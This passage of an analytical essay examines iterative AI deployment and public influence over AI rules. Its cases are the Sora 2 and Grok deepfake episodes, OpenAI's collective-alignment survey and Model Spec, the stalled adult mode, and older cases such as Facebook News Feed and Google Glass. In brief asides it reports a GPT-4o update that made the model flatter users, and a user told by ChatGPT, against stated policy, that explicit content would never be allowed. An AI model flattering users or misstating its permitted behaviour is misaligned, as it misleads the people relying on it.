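The ban may not cover everything people objected to in January. As the law firm Cooley paraphrases it, the ban applies to realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity. An edit that puts a colleague in a bikini may therefore be legal under this provision, although X now bars such edits of real people. European lawmakers agreed to the ban even though the rest of the package mostly loosened the AI Act, delaying its rules for high-risk systems and reducing paperwork for smaller firms.

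### Bargaining power and public authority

Sora's critics got results quickly because they were organized. The studios had lawyers and owned characters that OpenAI wanted to license, Cranston had a union and an agency, and King's family had an estate and a famous name. OpenAI revised its copyright rule in three days and settled with the performers in less than three weeks. The new rules may also protect people without these advantages, but those people did not help write the rules and have only the ordinary complaints procedure if the filters fail.

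Most of the women whose photos people altered with Grok had nothing to bargain with. A student who posts a selfie on X cannot threaten to withhold a license, and X would lose very little if she left. Public authorities could act for her because their power does not depend on her commercial value. But they acted only after the damage was done, and at first only in some countries.

Both episodes are evidence against the criticism that iterative deployment leads people to accept whatever a company releases. A few days after Sora's launch, Axios predicted that it would be another step in society's "grudging adjustment" to AI, but studios, families and governments refused to adjust and obtained limits. However, these reactions came within days or weeks and concerned the most offensive uses. They do not show whether people will slowly get used to milder ones, such as joke videos of dead comedians,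 which cause no scandal and which no powerful group opposes.

### Harm to people who never took part

The general objection that companies experiment on people without their consent is especially strong here, because harming the person in the image was often the whole purpose of making it. Unlike a user who enjoys a chatbot's flattery, a woman shown in a fake nude gets nothing from it, while the user who requested it gets the picture he wanted. A company that judged Grok's feature by usage and user ratings would see 4.6 million images in 11 days as a great success.

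Corrections also do little for the people whose experience prompted them. OpenAI could change the rules for future videos of King, and X could block future requests to undress someone, but neither could recall copies that people had already saved. OpenAI's case for releasing systems early assumes that mistakes can be reversed, but here reversing a policy can leave much of the harm in place.

Besides causing these harms, the releases mostly confirmed a norm the public already had. People knew before 2025 that it is wrong to make sexual images of someone who has not agreed, so the 3 million examples were not needed to establish it. OpenAI had required consent from living people on Sora's first day, and its safety documentation had listed "Likeness Misuse and Harmful Deepfakes" as a risk. Real use did provide useful evidence that the filters failed and that some people wanted conditions on their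 cameos, but OpenAI could have collected much of it from people who volunteered their own faces.

### Whether warnings would have been enough

The best defense of both releases is that warnings had not worked. Experts had warned about deepfakes for years, and in 2019 OpenAI had listed impersonation among the possible misuses of GPT-2. The United States still had no federal law against unauthorized digital replicas when Sora 2 appeared, and the European Commission left intimate imagery out of its proposal that November. Four months later, after Grok, both the Council and Parliament wanted a ban. Altman seems to be right that people give far more attention to a product than to a prediction. A norm doesn't protect anyone unless people enforce it, so these releases were useful even if they only led people to enforce an old one.

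This is a serious argument, but it supports Altman's approach less than it seems to. The public had already had seven weeks of the "taste" he wanted to give it when the Commission made its proposal, which still contained no ban. If lawmakers did change their minds because of Grok, they were responding to mass abuse, not to a controlled introduction to what AI could do. Disasters often lead to better laws, but that doesn't justify companies causing them.

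Warnings had also achieved more than the argument implies. Before any of these images appeared, DALL·E already blocked public figures, Sora required living people to opt in, and California and some other states protected actors' voices and likenesses. Warnings can also be concrete. OpenAI could have shown Cranston a video of himself, with his permission, or asked King's family to look at a few examples in private. Such small demonstrations would have attracted less public attention than a chart-topping app, but they would have reached the people whose objections eventually changed the rules.

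Altman also argued that rivals with weaker safeguards were coming, so society should practice on Sora first. He was right about the rivals, and Grok's feature arrived three months later. By then OpenAI had publicly apologized to an actor and agreed to protect performers from unauthorized copies, but xAI still launched a tool that let strangers undress people in photos. Whatever the public had learned from Sora 2 did not bind xAI. Only blocks by national governments and a law imposed a limit that did not depend on the company's agreement.

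## OpenAI's survey on how its models should behave

The people who changed Sora's rules had to complain after the launch, and having a lawyer or a union helped. OpenAI has also asked people in a survey how its models should behave. It published the survey of about 1,000 people in August 2025 and said it would use their answers to revise the Model Spec, its public document on model behavior. The survey was part of OpenAI's research on gathering public views and turning them into changes to the Spec, which it calls collective alignment. If the public has real influence over OpenAI's rules, the survey should have led to changes in the Spec, because OpenAI was deliberately trying to give the public that influence.

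### How OpenAI revises the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains who writes the Spec. Anyone at the company can comment on the text or propose a change, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final version. Dozens of employees have written parts of it, and many more, from research to legal and communications, have given their views.

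Most updates happen because people outside the company point out confusing rules or bad behavior, employees find ambiguities during development and testing, OpenAI changes one of its broader safety policies, or a new product needs rules that don't exist yet. The public can therefore influence the rules, and OpenAI says it has made many changes in response to feedback, but employees decide what to do with each suggestion.

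The overview of the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec lists three goals: deploying models that empower people, preventing serious harm, and maintaining the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. The third goal gives OpenAI a reason to listen to people who can sue or embarrass it, as Sora's critics could.

OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a constitution supplemented by case law. Broad principles can't anticipate every situation, and once rules are public, anyone who wants to change them has to do so openly. This is a fair argument for writing the rules down. But ChatGPT's users can't amend the Spec the way citizens or their representatives can usually amend a constitution. Mowshowitz pointed out in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that under the February 2025 version, OpenAI holds the highest level of authority, which lets it change the other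 rules.

When training produces behavior that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and adjusts either the behavior or the Spec. Sometimes the rule does need fixing, but this approach also lets OpenAI rewrite a rule to match what its models already do. Critics of iterative deployment would say this normalizes the behavior in writing. After a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users, OpenAI kept its rule against flattery and fixed the model.

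### What the participants did

The participants lived in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan, with about a third in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their native language. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), they varied widely in age, education and how much they used AI.

OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 invented prompts instead of asking them to read the Model Spec. It selected these prompts because people might reasonably disagree about the ideal reply. Each prompt came with four responses. OpenAI generated three to cover a range of realistic opinions about how to answer, and took the fourth from GPT-4o. Participants ranked the responses and explained why. They also scored criteria that OpenAI had written for judging the responses, and wrote some of their own.

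To compare these rankings with its Model Spec, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model instructed to rank the same four responses according to the Spec. When the ranker was GPT-5 Thinking, people agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

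The survey doesn't clearly support OpenAI's case for iterative deployment. People judged sample replies to made-up requests, so OpenAI could have asked most of the same questions before releasing a model. Some surely drew on their experience with chatbots, but the published averages don't show whether that experience changed their answers.

### What 80% agreement means

OpenAI describes the data as pairwise preferences, so agreement presumably means that a participant and the ranker put two responses in the same order. Four responses form six pairs. If a participant ranks them A, B, C, D and the ranker ranks them B, A, C, D, they agree on five of the six pairs, or 83%. An average of 80% therefore means slightly more than one reversed pair per prompt. Random rankings would agree on half the pairs on average, so 80% is well above chance but less impressive than it sounds.

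It also matters which pair they reverse, although any reversed pair counts the same toward the average. Disagreeing about the two worst responses has little practical importance, because ChatGPT shouldn't give either of them. In the example, though, they disagree about the best response, which is the one a user would get.

The choice of prompts also affects the figure. Suppose, hypothetically, that people agree with the ranker 90% of the time on honesty and 60% of the time on politics and sex. If a third of the comparisons are about politics and sex, overall agreement is 80%. If half are, it is 75%, even though people's views and the Spec are unchanged. OpenAI deliberately chose contentious subjects, which probably lowered agreement compared with everyday use of ChatGPT. But no natural mix of prompts would give the "true" level of public agreement with the Spec.

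A more basic problem is that the ranker may agree with people for reasons unrelated to the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the underlying model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Where the wording is vague, the ranker might favor answers people tend to like. Researchers could check by giving it no Spec, or one with some rules reversed, and measuring how far agreement falls. If agreement stayed near 80%, the survey would provide very little evidence about whether people endorse OpenAI's rules.

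### From rankings to proposed rules

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In the automated one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in where participants and the ranker differed, proposed changes to the Spec, and tested whether each change brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. The researchers kept the changes that did. They tried giving the model large batches of conversations, which can reveal broad patterns, and single conversations, which allow closer analysis. Batches and single conversations led to many of the same proposals.

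In the other approach, a researcher read the participants' answers and drafted changes. A reasoning model then judged whether people's written explanations supported each change, contradicted it or didn't address it. This approach caught things the automated process missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants cared about indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI expects this approach to work badly as the surveys grow, because no researcher can read the explanations of a million people.

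The automated route is somewhat circular because the same ranker is used to identify the disagreement and to check whether a proposal has fixed it. If the ranker misinterprets a rule, the recommended wording may correct only that misinterpretation. OpenAI warns that the results can change with the model used. The researcher-led route avoids some of these problems but depends on one researcher's interpretation of what participants meant. OpenAI wrote that finding out for certain would require going back to people and asking them about the proposed change.

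OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It distinguished clarifications of existing principles from changes to the principles themselves, and said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with greater authority. Reviewers weighed participants' preferences against safety policy, technical constraints and product changes already under way. They also considered dangers that the survey couldn't reveal, such as the possibility that a permissive rule might enable mass manipulation.

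### What OpenAI adopted and what it turned down

Two summaries of the study, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), describe the same change that OpenAI adopted and the same two that it declined.

OpenAI adopted a change to the rule on political content that removed some ambiguity but barely changed what a user could ask for. The new wording, in the October 2025 Spec, lets its models write political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, politician or party, provided it doesn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The April version had already allowed general persuasive content that supported or criticized a specific politician, party or campaign. Both versions include the same example, in which the model agrees to write a speech for "Candidate X".

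The October version also adds an example in which the model writes a paragraph arguing that conversion therapy for gay and trans people is outdated and harmful, and a refusal counts as a violation. Criticism of pseudoscience was one of the gaps in the survey, so the example probably came from the survey, although the Spec doesn't link the two.

OpenAI did not adopt the participants' preferences on two larger questions. Many favored letting its models tailor political content to individuals, which OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale, personalized political targeting. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off until it had done more research and product work.

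The refusal on politics is easy to defend. In one of the Spec's examples, a 41-year-old father of two daughters asks the model to talk him out of voting for Candidate X. A reply written for him might look like the most helpful one. But as OpenAI notes in the example, if the model wrote such replies, anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. A campaign could do this for thousands of voters. Someone ranking four replies to one man has no particular reason to think about that, and might oppose tailored persuasion after hearing the argument.

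OpenAI cited this limitation as a reason for caution about larger changes, saying that the study revealed individual preferences on specific prompts and that consequential changes would require more deliberation and expert input. That is reasonable, but the same limitation applies to the 80% figure. People who agreed with the ranker hadn't weighed the wider effects either. If a ranking is too shallow to justify changing a rule, it is also too shallow to show that people endorse the existing one.

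### Who made the decision

Critics of iterative deployment say that a company's revisions can pass for decisions by society, and much of the survey's design supports their criticism. OpenAI selected the prompts, so participants could raise only the issues that those prompts brought up. It produced the responses, so a participant who disliked all four could only rank them and write down what was missing, which OpenAI's model or researcher then had to notice. OpenAI also chose which proposals to accept and built the ranker that measured agreement.

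Finally, OpenAI didn't take the resulting rules back to the participants. This may be the most damaging omission because it would have been fairly easy to fix. OpenAI had already recruited 1,000 people and could have asked them whether the new political wording matched what they meant. It had apparently done something similar before. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules and examples of model behavior. OpenAI said those studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives, though they had led directly to some changes.

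OpenAI disclosed these limits itself. It wrote in August that "we did not directly validate our final model spec proposals with participants", that its choice of prompts had shaped the feedback, and that a heavily automated process "may not offer enough legitimacy". It called the work an early-stage experiment. OpenAI was less modest in its summary of the results, where it wrote that people "largely agree with the Spec" and that it had "adopted changes from the disagreements". Both statements are accurate, but someone who read only the summary would probably think the public had much more say than it did.

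The objection would be weaker if the participants had discovered something. Perhaps they did, at least about one another, since OpenAI learned that support for tailored political content was more common than its rules implied. But participants judged the prompts individually, and the procedure didn't require them to hear anyone else's reasons or reach a shared conclusion. OpenAI's staff constructed norms from the opinions the survey collected.

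### The case for publishing the rules anyway

OpenAI's best reply is that its decisions are more open to challenge than most companies' decisions. When the first Model Spec appeared in 2024, Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that even a bad spec would be worth publishing, because people could then debate how a model should behave, request specific changes, and tell whether a strange response was intended.

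The survey supports his view. Anyone can compare the April and October versions and see how little the political rule changed. OpenAI also released the participants' answers, so outsiders could test a different ranker or count the votes differently. And because OpenAI gave reasons for its refusals, critics can dispute those reasons. A critic might accept that political targeting is dangerous, for example, but argue that voters should be able to request tailored arguments for both sides.

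These advantages, which the people depicted by Grok lacked, have limits. The released data include opinions only on the prompts OpenAI asked about. Checking for changes to the Spec also takes work. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it would no longer write a blog post for every update, so readers may have to compare the public versions themselves.

More importantly, people can criticize a decision without having made it. A landlord who posts the house rules and explains them treats tenants better than one who makes up rules as he goes along. The tenants can complain more effectively, and may well get a bad rule changed. But they still didn't write the rules, and the rules don't show what they want.

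### What happened to adult mode

Erotica is a useful case to follow because users, survey participants and OpenAI's chief executive all wanted roughly the same policy, which OpenAI still hasn't adopted.

OpenAI's first Model Spec, in 2024, included a rule that models should not respond with "not safe for work" content, according to *Introducing the Model Spec*. Many users and developers then asked for a "grown-up mode". By April 2025, OpenAI had written in the Spec that it was exploring how to allow erotica in age-appropriate contexts while still prohibiting sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. The large share of August participants who supported erotica for adults were therefore agreeing with a direction OpenAI had already announced.

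OpenAI's reasons for waiting made sense. It noted that participants had judged erotica without considering children's safety or whether users might become emotionally reliant on a chatbot. A person can want erotica for themselves and still not want a company to offer it until the company can keep 13-year-olds from using it.

Seven weeks after OpenAI published the survey, Altman announced that the company would allow erotica for verified adults. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* dates the announcement to 15 October 2025. It isn't clear what OpenAI learned in those weeks that answered its own concerns, and it had not asked participants what safeguards they would consider sufficient.

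The Spec itself changed less. On 27 October it still barred erotica outside contexts such as science, history, news and art, and OpenAI was still "exploring" how to allow it. But the rule's level of authority had changed. In April it had been a "platform" rule, like the rules against hateful content and revealing private information. By October those two were "root" rules, which no later instruction can override, while the rule on erotica was a "system" rule, which OpenAI can override with its own message to the model. OpenAI mentioned a user's age as a reason to vary such rules, so it could now lift the restriction for adults while leaving the general rule in place. It promised to be transparent about significant changes made this way.

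Users noticed that ChatGPT didn't match what OpenAI had promised. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, one person who expected the feature in December reported that ChatGPT had told them it would never allow explicit content. ChatGPT is a poor source on OpenAI's plans, but the user also asked a good question about what OpenAI meant by "erotica."

OpenAI moved its target for adult mode from December to the first quarter of 2026. Thubron reports that some executives were worried. Ryan Beiermeister, then vice president of product policy, spoke out against the plan. OpenAI later dismissed her over a discrimination allegation, which she denies, and said the dismissal was unrelated to her opposition to adult mode. Investors were also uneasy after what had happened with Grok.

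OpenAI had meanwhile begun using software to predict which users were under 18, and some adults complained that it had mistaken them for teenagers. In Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, a spokesperson said the company was delaying the feature's launch to focus on work that was "a higher priority for more users right now", but still believed in "treating adults like adults". OpenAI then put the feature on indefinite hold as it shifted its attention to business products. According to Thubron, that shift was also why it ended Sora.

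On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as 13 to 17, with tighter limits on explicit sexual content (Elgan, 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*). In early September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that adult mode still had no launch date and that the existing restrictions on erotica remained. In October the child safety group Common Sense Media called the teen version an unacceptable risk after finding that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

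OpenAI may have been right to wait each time, but the survey seems to have had little effect on the outcome. The participants' support didn't prevent the deferral, and the reasons OpenAI gave for the later delays concerned its priorities, not a change in public opinion. Nobody outside the company could require the feature or permanently rule it out. Because OpenAI never released adult mode, people also didn't get the firsthand experience that is so important to its rationale.

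### Designs that would give the public more power

In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), the philosopher John Dewey argued that a public forms when an activity seriously affects people who are not party to it, and they recognize a shared interest in controlling its effects. He also thought that policies should be treated as working hypotheses, much like in iterative deployment. But he believed the people affected had to take part in the inquiry by communicating with one another, finding out what was happening to them and deciding what to do about it. The survey's thousand participants were a statistical sample of the public, but they did not form a public in Dewey's sense because they ranked responses separately.

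In 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each to teams developing democratic processes for deciding which rules AI systems should follow. Several teams had participants deliberate, or looked for statements that people with opposing views could both support. OpenAI said from the start that it did not intend the results to be binding, at least for now. The grants led to OpenAI's collective alignment research, but the 2025 survey left out much of the deliberation.

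The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, Anthropic's term for the written principles it uses to train its models. Participants voted on one another's statements on Polis, an online platform, and could add their own, which let them raise issues the organizers hadn't thought of. The resulting principles overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. Anthropic then trained one model on each set. The two performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias.

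This gave participants more control over the agenda than OpenAI's survey did and tested their principles in a working model, but it didn't give them control over the product. The organizers still chose whom to invite, removed some statements and rewrote the rest as principles suitable for training. Anthropic treated the model as research and did not replace its own constitution with the public one, although it later adopted a principle on disability rights from the project.

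By March 2026, OpenAI's process still gave outsiders no vote or veto. OpenAI described collective alignment as a "public feedback mechanism", and its own staff kept the final decision. A month later, Altman promised democratic processes but didn't name one that could overrule the company.

Simply making the survey binding would be a bad idea. A thousand people who read English have no authority to decide what political persuasion voters everywhere will face, and some of the people most affected by erotica on ChatGPT would be children. OpenAI was right to worry about harms that a ranking of responses can't capture. When a rule mainly protects people other than the user, it is better for a legislature to settle it, as the EU's did with nudifier apps.

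But many defaults are less fraught, such as how readily ChatGPT criticizes a user's work or how often it brings up old conversations. OpenAI could let an independent organization choose the prompts for these. It could also give participants the arguments on each side and show them the final wording before it took effect. Above all, it could say in advance what level of support would oblige it to change a default or leave it alone. The public could then reject something OpenAI wanted, and anyone could check whether the company had abided by the result.

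## Facebook's News Feed and Google Glass

OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than four years ago, which is too recent to tell whether people who stop objecting to an AI product have changed their minds or just got tired of complaining. The outcomes of two older products are clearer. Facebook launched its News Feed in 2006, and hundreds of thousands of members protested within days, but the feed became the center of the site. Google began public trials of Glass, a small computer worn like spectacles, in 2013 and stopped selling it to consumers less than two years later.

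### The protest against News Feed

Early on Tuesday, 5 September 2006, Facebook changed what its roughly 9 million members, mostly college students, saw when they logged in. Until then, they had to visit a friend's profile to see what was new. News Feed now collected their friends' activity on the homepage, and Mini-Feed listed each person's recent activity on their profile. Graham-Felsen's *The Facebook Rebellion* gives examples, such as Tim changing his relationship status to "It's Complicated". The entries were time-stamped, so if Jenny removed Bill as a friend during her chemistry class, her other friends could see when she did it.

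Members organized the protest on Facebook itself. A group called Students Against Facebook News Feed had close to 100,000 members in less than a day, according to *Facebook Users Revolt, Facebook Replies* (Arrington, 2006). Teller reports in *Facebook.com News Feeds Cause Dissent* that it had 284,000 by 6 September and more than 744,000 the following week, or about 8% of all Facebook members. Joining took only a click, so membership is weak evidence of how strongly people felt. News Feed helped the protest grow by showing members which groups their friends had joined.

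Many protesters wanted Facebook to remove the feature. According to the Pepperdine Graphic, a student newspaper, they demanded at least a way to take themselves out of the feeds. On 8 September Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, apologized in an open letter, reproduced in the blog post *Facebook Eating Crow* (2006). "We really messed this one up," he wrote, adding that the company had been "coding nonstop for two days" to build better privacy controls.

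Facebook (2006) announced that members could now block stories about things such as their comments, wall posts, new friends and ended relationships, and could remove the time stamps from Mini-Feed. Zuckerberg said this gave users control "just as they requested". But another blog post from that day, *Facebook Update* (2006), noted that users still couldn't hide their own feed completely or hide other people's.

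The protest therefore reached Zuckerberg, the person in charge, almost at once, and Facebook changed the product within three days. But he apologized for explaining the feeds badly and giving people too little control over them, which excluded the possibility that Facebook shouldn't have feeds at all.

News Feed survived this protest and many later ones. Lorenzetti (2014) reports in *Why Facebook will endure even when it enrages its users* that a Dutch nonprofit urged people to leave Facebook for 99 days in 2014, after researchers altered the posts that 700,000 users saw in their feeds. Perhaps most people had come to like the feed by then, or the controls had satisfied them. But many may have stayed because leaving meant losing touch with their friends. Graham-Felsen noted in 2006 that students found it hard to delete their profiles because Facebook was so vital to campus life. Continued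 use fits all of these explanations, so it can't show that people accepted the feed on its merits.

### Why people objected to information they had already shared

Ruchi Sanghvi, Facebook's product manager for the feeds, told users that the feeds "do not give out any information that wasn't already visible". This was correct, but The Dartmouth's *Facebook changes spark controversy* (2006) reports that it didn't satisfy people who considered News Feed an attack on their privacy.

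danah boyd, a social media researcher who writes her name in lower case, explained why in *Facebook's Privacy Trainwreck* (2008). People's friends could already find the information with some effort. What disturbed people was a sense of exposure and invasion, which boyd attributes to "social convergence", the merging of social settings that people had kept apart. She compares it to shouting over loud music at a party when the music suddenly stops. A student who changed her relationship status before News Feed might have expected a few close friends to notice over the next week. Now Facebook told all her friends at once.

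boyd had put the point more generally in a 2006 essay, which the blog post *danah on Facebook and privacy* (2006) summarizes: "Privacy is an experience that people have, not a state of data." Engineers tend to treat privacy as a list of who may see what. Under that definition News Feed changed nothing, and the protest makes no sense.

The objections to News Feed are good evidence for norm discovery, and better than most of the evidence from OpenAI's releases. Few Facebook members in 2005 would have said that a friend could violate their privacy by seeing something they had deliberately shown that friend. By using News Feed, they learned that they cared about how easily information traveled as well as who was allowed to see it. People who had never used Facebook could understand the objection once they heard it.

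The underlying principle was older, though. In 1989 the US Supreme Court had recognized a privacy interest in the FBI's compiled criminal records, even though the public could find many of the individual records in courthouses around the country. boyd also mentions Cobot, a program that upset people in an online chat community by reporting statistics on how they interacted, and asks, "When are we going to learn?" Facebook's members discovered how an existing norm applied to their profiles, but someone who knew these precedents could have warned the company beforehand.

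The company also acted on only part of what its members had learned. It added settings that let them restrict particular kinds of stories, but kept broadcasting as the default. In a later article, reposted as *Why Privacy Is Not Dead* (2010), boyd argued that controlling access is only part of privacy, because people also need to understand the social context and have a sense of how others pass their information around.

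### Zuckerberg's claim that the norm had changed

In an interview on 8 January 2010, Zuckerberg said people had become comfortable sharing more information, "more openly and with more people". He called this a social norm that had "evolved over time" and said Facebook's role was to keep up with it, as Dark Reading's *Facebook CEO* reports. About a month earlier, Facebook had changed its default settings to make status updates visible to the entire web unless the user objected. The ACLU of Northern California's *Is Privacy on Facebook So Last Decade?* notes that Facebook had presented that overhaul as giving people "even greater control" over their information.

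Zuckerberg also said in the interview, "We decided that these would be the social norms now." The blog post *Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg* (2010) mocks this as an admission that Facebook was inventing the norms it claimed to follow. A more charitable reading is that the company had judged what the norms were and then built the settings to match. In that case he was making a factual claim, and researchers were collecting the data to test it.

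Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti (2012), in *Silent Listeners*, followed 5,076 people who belonged to Carnegie Mellon University's Facebook network in 2005, most of them undergraduates. They took a snapshot of the same people's profiles in each of seven years, using an account that belonged to the network but had no friends in it. What the account could see was what these people showed to strangers at their university. The researchers recorded whether each person displayed twelve kinds of information that had been on Facebook profiles from the start. Five of them show the pattern:

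| Visible to strangers in the network | 2005 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthdate | 86% | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Political affiliation | 60% | 14% | 8% | 6% |
| High school | 86% | 22% | 39% | 41% |
| Hometown | 79% | 14% | 33% | 41% |
| Favorite music | 67% | 14% | 37% | 36% |

Between 2005 and 2009, these users began showing strangers much less of everything in the table. The 2009 snapshot dates from 4 October, three months before the interview in which Zuckerberg said people had grown comfortable with sharing more openly.

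Then the share of users showing their high school, hometown or favorite music rose sharply. Stutzman and colleagues trace this to two changes Facebook made between the snapshots. In December 2009 it introduced a new privacy interface. According to a later complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission, the interface overrode some choices people had already made, for example by making friend lists public even if their owners had restricted them to friends. In April 2010 Facebook started turning entries such as hometowns and favorite bands into links to public pages. The screen that asked people to agree had no button for refusing. It offered "Link All" and "Ask Me Later", with an option in smaller type to choose pages individually.

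The researchers found that seven kinds of information became significantly more visible, and all seven were kinds that Facebook had converted into links. Birthdates and political affiliations, which it hadn't converted, became less visible. If people had become more open, it would be a strange coincidence that they did so only about the entries Facebook had just changed.

The study has limits. Students who joined Facebook in 2005 were looking for jobs a few years later and may have hidden their profiles for that reason, which could explain some of the decline but not the reversal. The researchers also couldn't tell whether someone had deleted an entry or hidden it. Carnegie Mellon students were not typical of Facebook's 350 million users in 2010, though Stutzman and colleagues cite surveys and a study of New York users that also found people sharing less with the public over time.

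Zuckerberg was probably right that people were sharing more. Facebook said in 2011 that the amount the average user shared was doubling every year, and Stutzman and colleagues infer that most of the increase went to friends, an audience users thought they had chosen. By sharing more with friends, users also disclosed more to Facebook, to outside apps and indirectly to advertisers, the "silent listeners" of the study's title. The researchers suggest that privacy settings may have contributed to the increase, because other experiments had found that people disclose more when they feel in control. If so, the controls that calmed the News Feed protest could also have encouraged people to post more.

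This matters for iterative deployment because a developer usually learns about norms by watching what users do. Someone who saw only the figures from 2009 onward would conclude that Carnegie Mellon's users had become more willing to tell strangers where they came from, when the figures actually reflected Facebook's own decision. A company that reads behavior this way can change a default, see that most people go along with it, and cite this as evidence that the default is what people want.

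OpenAI's 0.1% figure for GPT-4o has the same weakness, because the model was no longer the default. OpenAI would learn more about whether people approve of a behavior by asking new users to choose between two settings, with neither preselected. It could also compare a setting it has changed with a similar one it has left alone, much as Stutzman and colleagues used birthdates to rule out a general shift toward openness.

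### The reaction to Google Glass

Glass had a small display above the wearer's right eye and a camera that could record what the wearer was looking at. In April 2013 Google began selling it for $1,500 to selected customers it called Explorers. It opened sales to any American adult in May 2014 and ended them in January 2015.

The 5 Point Cafe, a bar in Seattle, announced a ban on Glass in March 2013, before the first Explorers had received their devices. Its owner admitted this was partly a joke, but other bars followed. Casinos and cinemas also banned Glass, mostly to enforce existing rules against cheating and piracy. People called inconsiderate wearers "Glassholes", and in February 2014 Google advised Explorers not to be "creepy or rude".

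There were also several reports of people attacking Glass wearers in public, according to *Through Google Colored Glass(es)*, an academic essay on wearable technology. It cites an April 2014 poll by the research firm Toluna as finding that 72% of the public "hated" Glass because of privacy concerns. Very few of those people could have worn Glass or met someone who did, so the poll mostly measured their reaction to the idea. Salon's *We are all glassholes now* (2015) describes a "tidal wave" of parodies on YouTube and late-night television, which is probably where many people encountered Glass.

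Glass might have failed even if nobody had minded the camera. It cost more than most laptops, its battery ran out quickly, and it did little that a phone couldn't. Many people in San Francisco also resented the wealthy technology workers who wore it. The claim that society considered Glass and rejected it is therefore too simple.

Google continued to sell versions of Glass to businesses until 2023, for uses such as showing instructions to factory workers who needed both hands free. Everyone on a factory floor can know what the glasses are for, and the employer can set rules for recording. People had objected to strangers wearing a camera on their face in bars and other social settings. Google's original plan for Glass had not followed this fairly precise norm.

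### Kudina and Verbeek on how values change

*Ethics from Within* (2019), a study of Glass by the philosophers Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek, provides the best philosophical support for norm discovery. It starts from the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology is easy to change only before its effects are clear, and adds that a new technology can also change the values people use to judge it. Someone who evaluated Glass in 2012 by the prevailing idea of privacy might have been using a standard that few people would still hold once Glass was common.

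Kudina and Verbeek reject two existing ways of dealing with this. One is to write scenarios about how morality might change, which they consider too speculative to be reliable. The other is to treat introducing a technology as a social experiment and set conditions for it, as Ibo van de Poel does. They think this second approach gives up on anticipating the technology's consequences.

Their alternative draws on the theory of technological mediation, which Verbeek helped develop. The theory holds that technologies shape how people perceive the world and therefore what they see as a moral question. Verbeek's best-known example is the ultrasound scan. By showing a fetus as a separate person and possible patient, a scan can make expectant parents responsible for decisions that earlier parents never faced. Nobody could have written out the ethics of those decisions before scans existed, because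 scans helped create the decisions.

To observe this process with Glass, Kudina and Verbeek analyzed online discussions from a period when people knew about the device but few owned one. They examined how commenters explained what privacy meant to them, not just whether they supported or opposed Glass. The device raised questions that older ideas of privacy had not clearly answered. People on a street expect strangers to see them, for instance, but it was unclear whether they also have to accept that any stranger who glances at them might be filming. The two philosophers call this process "morality in the making". They argue that studying it allows a "modest" kind of anticipation, based on the meanings people are already giving to a value.

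If they are right, OpenAI has a good answer to critics who say that existing standards already cover how AI should behave. "Respect people's privacy" was an existing standard in 2012, but people had to work out what it required of Glass, and doing so changed what they meant by it. This would be more than getting used to a product, since people could understand privacy better and still reject the device, as many did.

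But the study supports early discussion more than early release. Most commenters had not worn Glass and had seen it largely in videos and news reports. The Seattle bar made its rule before any customer could have worn Glass there. A public demonstration seems to have been enough to start people rethinking privacy, and a company can demonstrate a product without selling it.

The method also can't show that contact changed anyone's mind. That would require earlier statements from the same people, and the comments were collected during a single period. People who argue about a gadget online are also unlikely to represent the people who will be in front of its camera.

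A deeper problem is that values can change for the worse, and the theory doesn't say how to tell when they have. Zuckerberg could have used it in 2010 to argue that people had revised the meaning of privacy by using Facebook. If a technology changes both people's behavior and the standard they judge it by, their later approval is weak evidence that the change was good. Kudina and Verbeek want to follow such changes early, while people can still influence them. This seems sensible, but it requires someone other than the developer to have that influence, and Facebook's members didn't have it.

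### Camera glasses since Google Glass

If people had worked out a lasting norm against wearing cameras in social settings, later camera glasses should have met similar resistance. When Snap, the maker of Snapchat, announced its Spectacles in 2016, an essay from the Prindle Institute, an ethics center, predicted that they would cause much less concern than Glass. It left open whether this was for morally relevant reasons or because of "a slippery slope of comfort with being monitored". People had some reason to object less, since Spectacles recorded only short clips and had lights that showed when they were filming. Spectacles also sold badly, so most people never had to decide what they thought of them. In 2017 Snap wrote off about $40 million, largely for unsold stock.

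Meta, Facebook's parent company, has had much more success with the glasses it makes with EssilorLuxottica, the owner of Ray-Ban. EssilorLuxottica said in February 2025 that it had sold two million pairs since October 2023. Google never published sales figures for Glass, but it almost certainly sold far fewer. Meta's glasses also put a camera on the wearer's face, but they have not been banned or ridiculed nearly as widely as Glass was.

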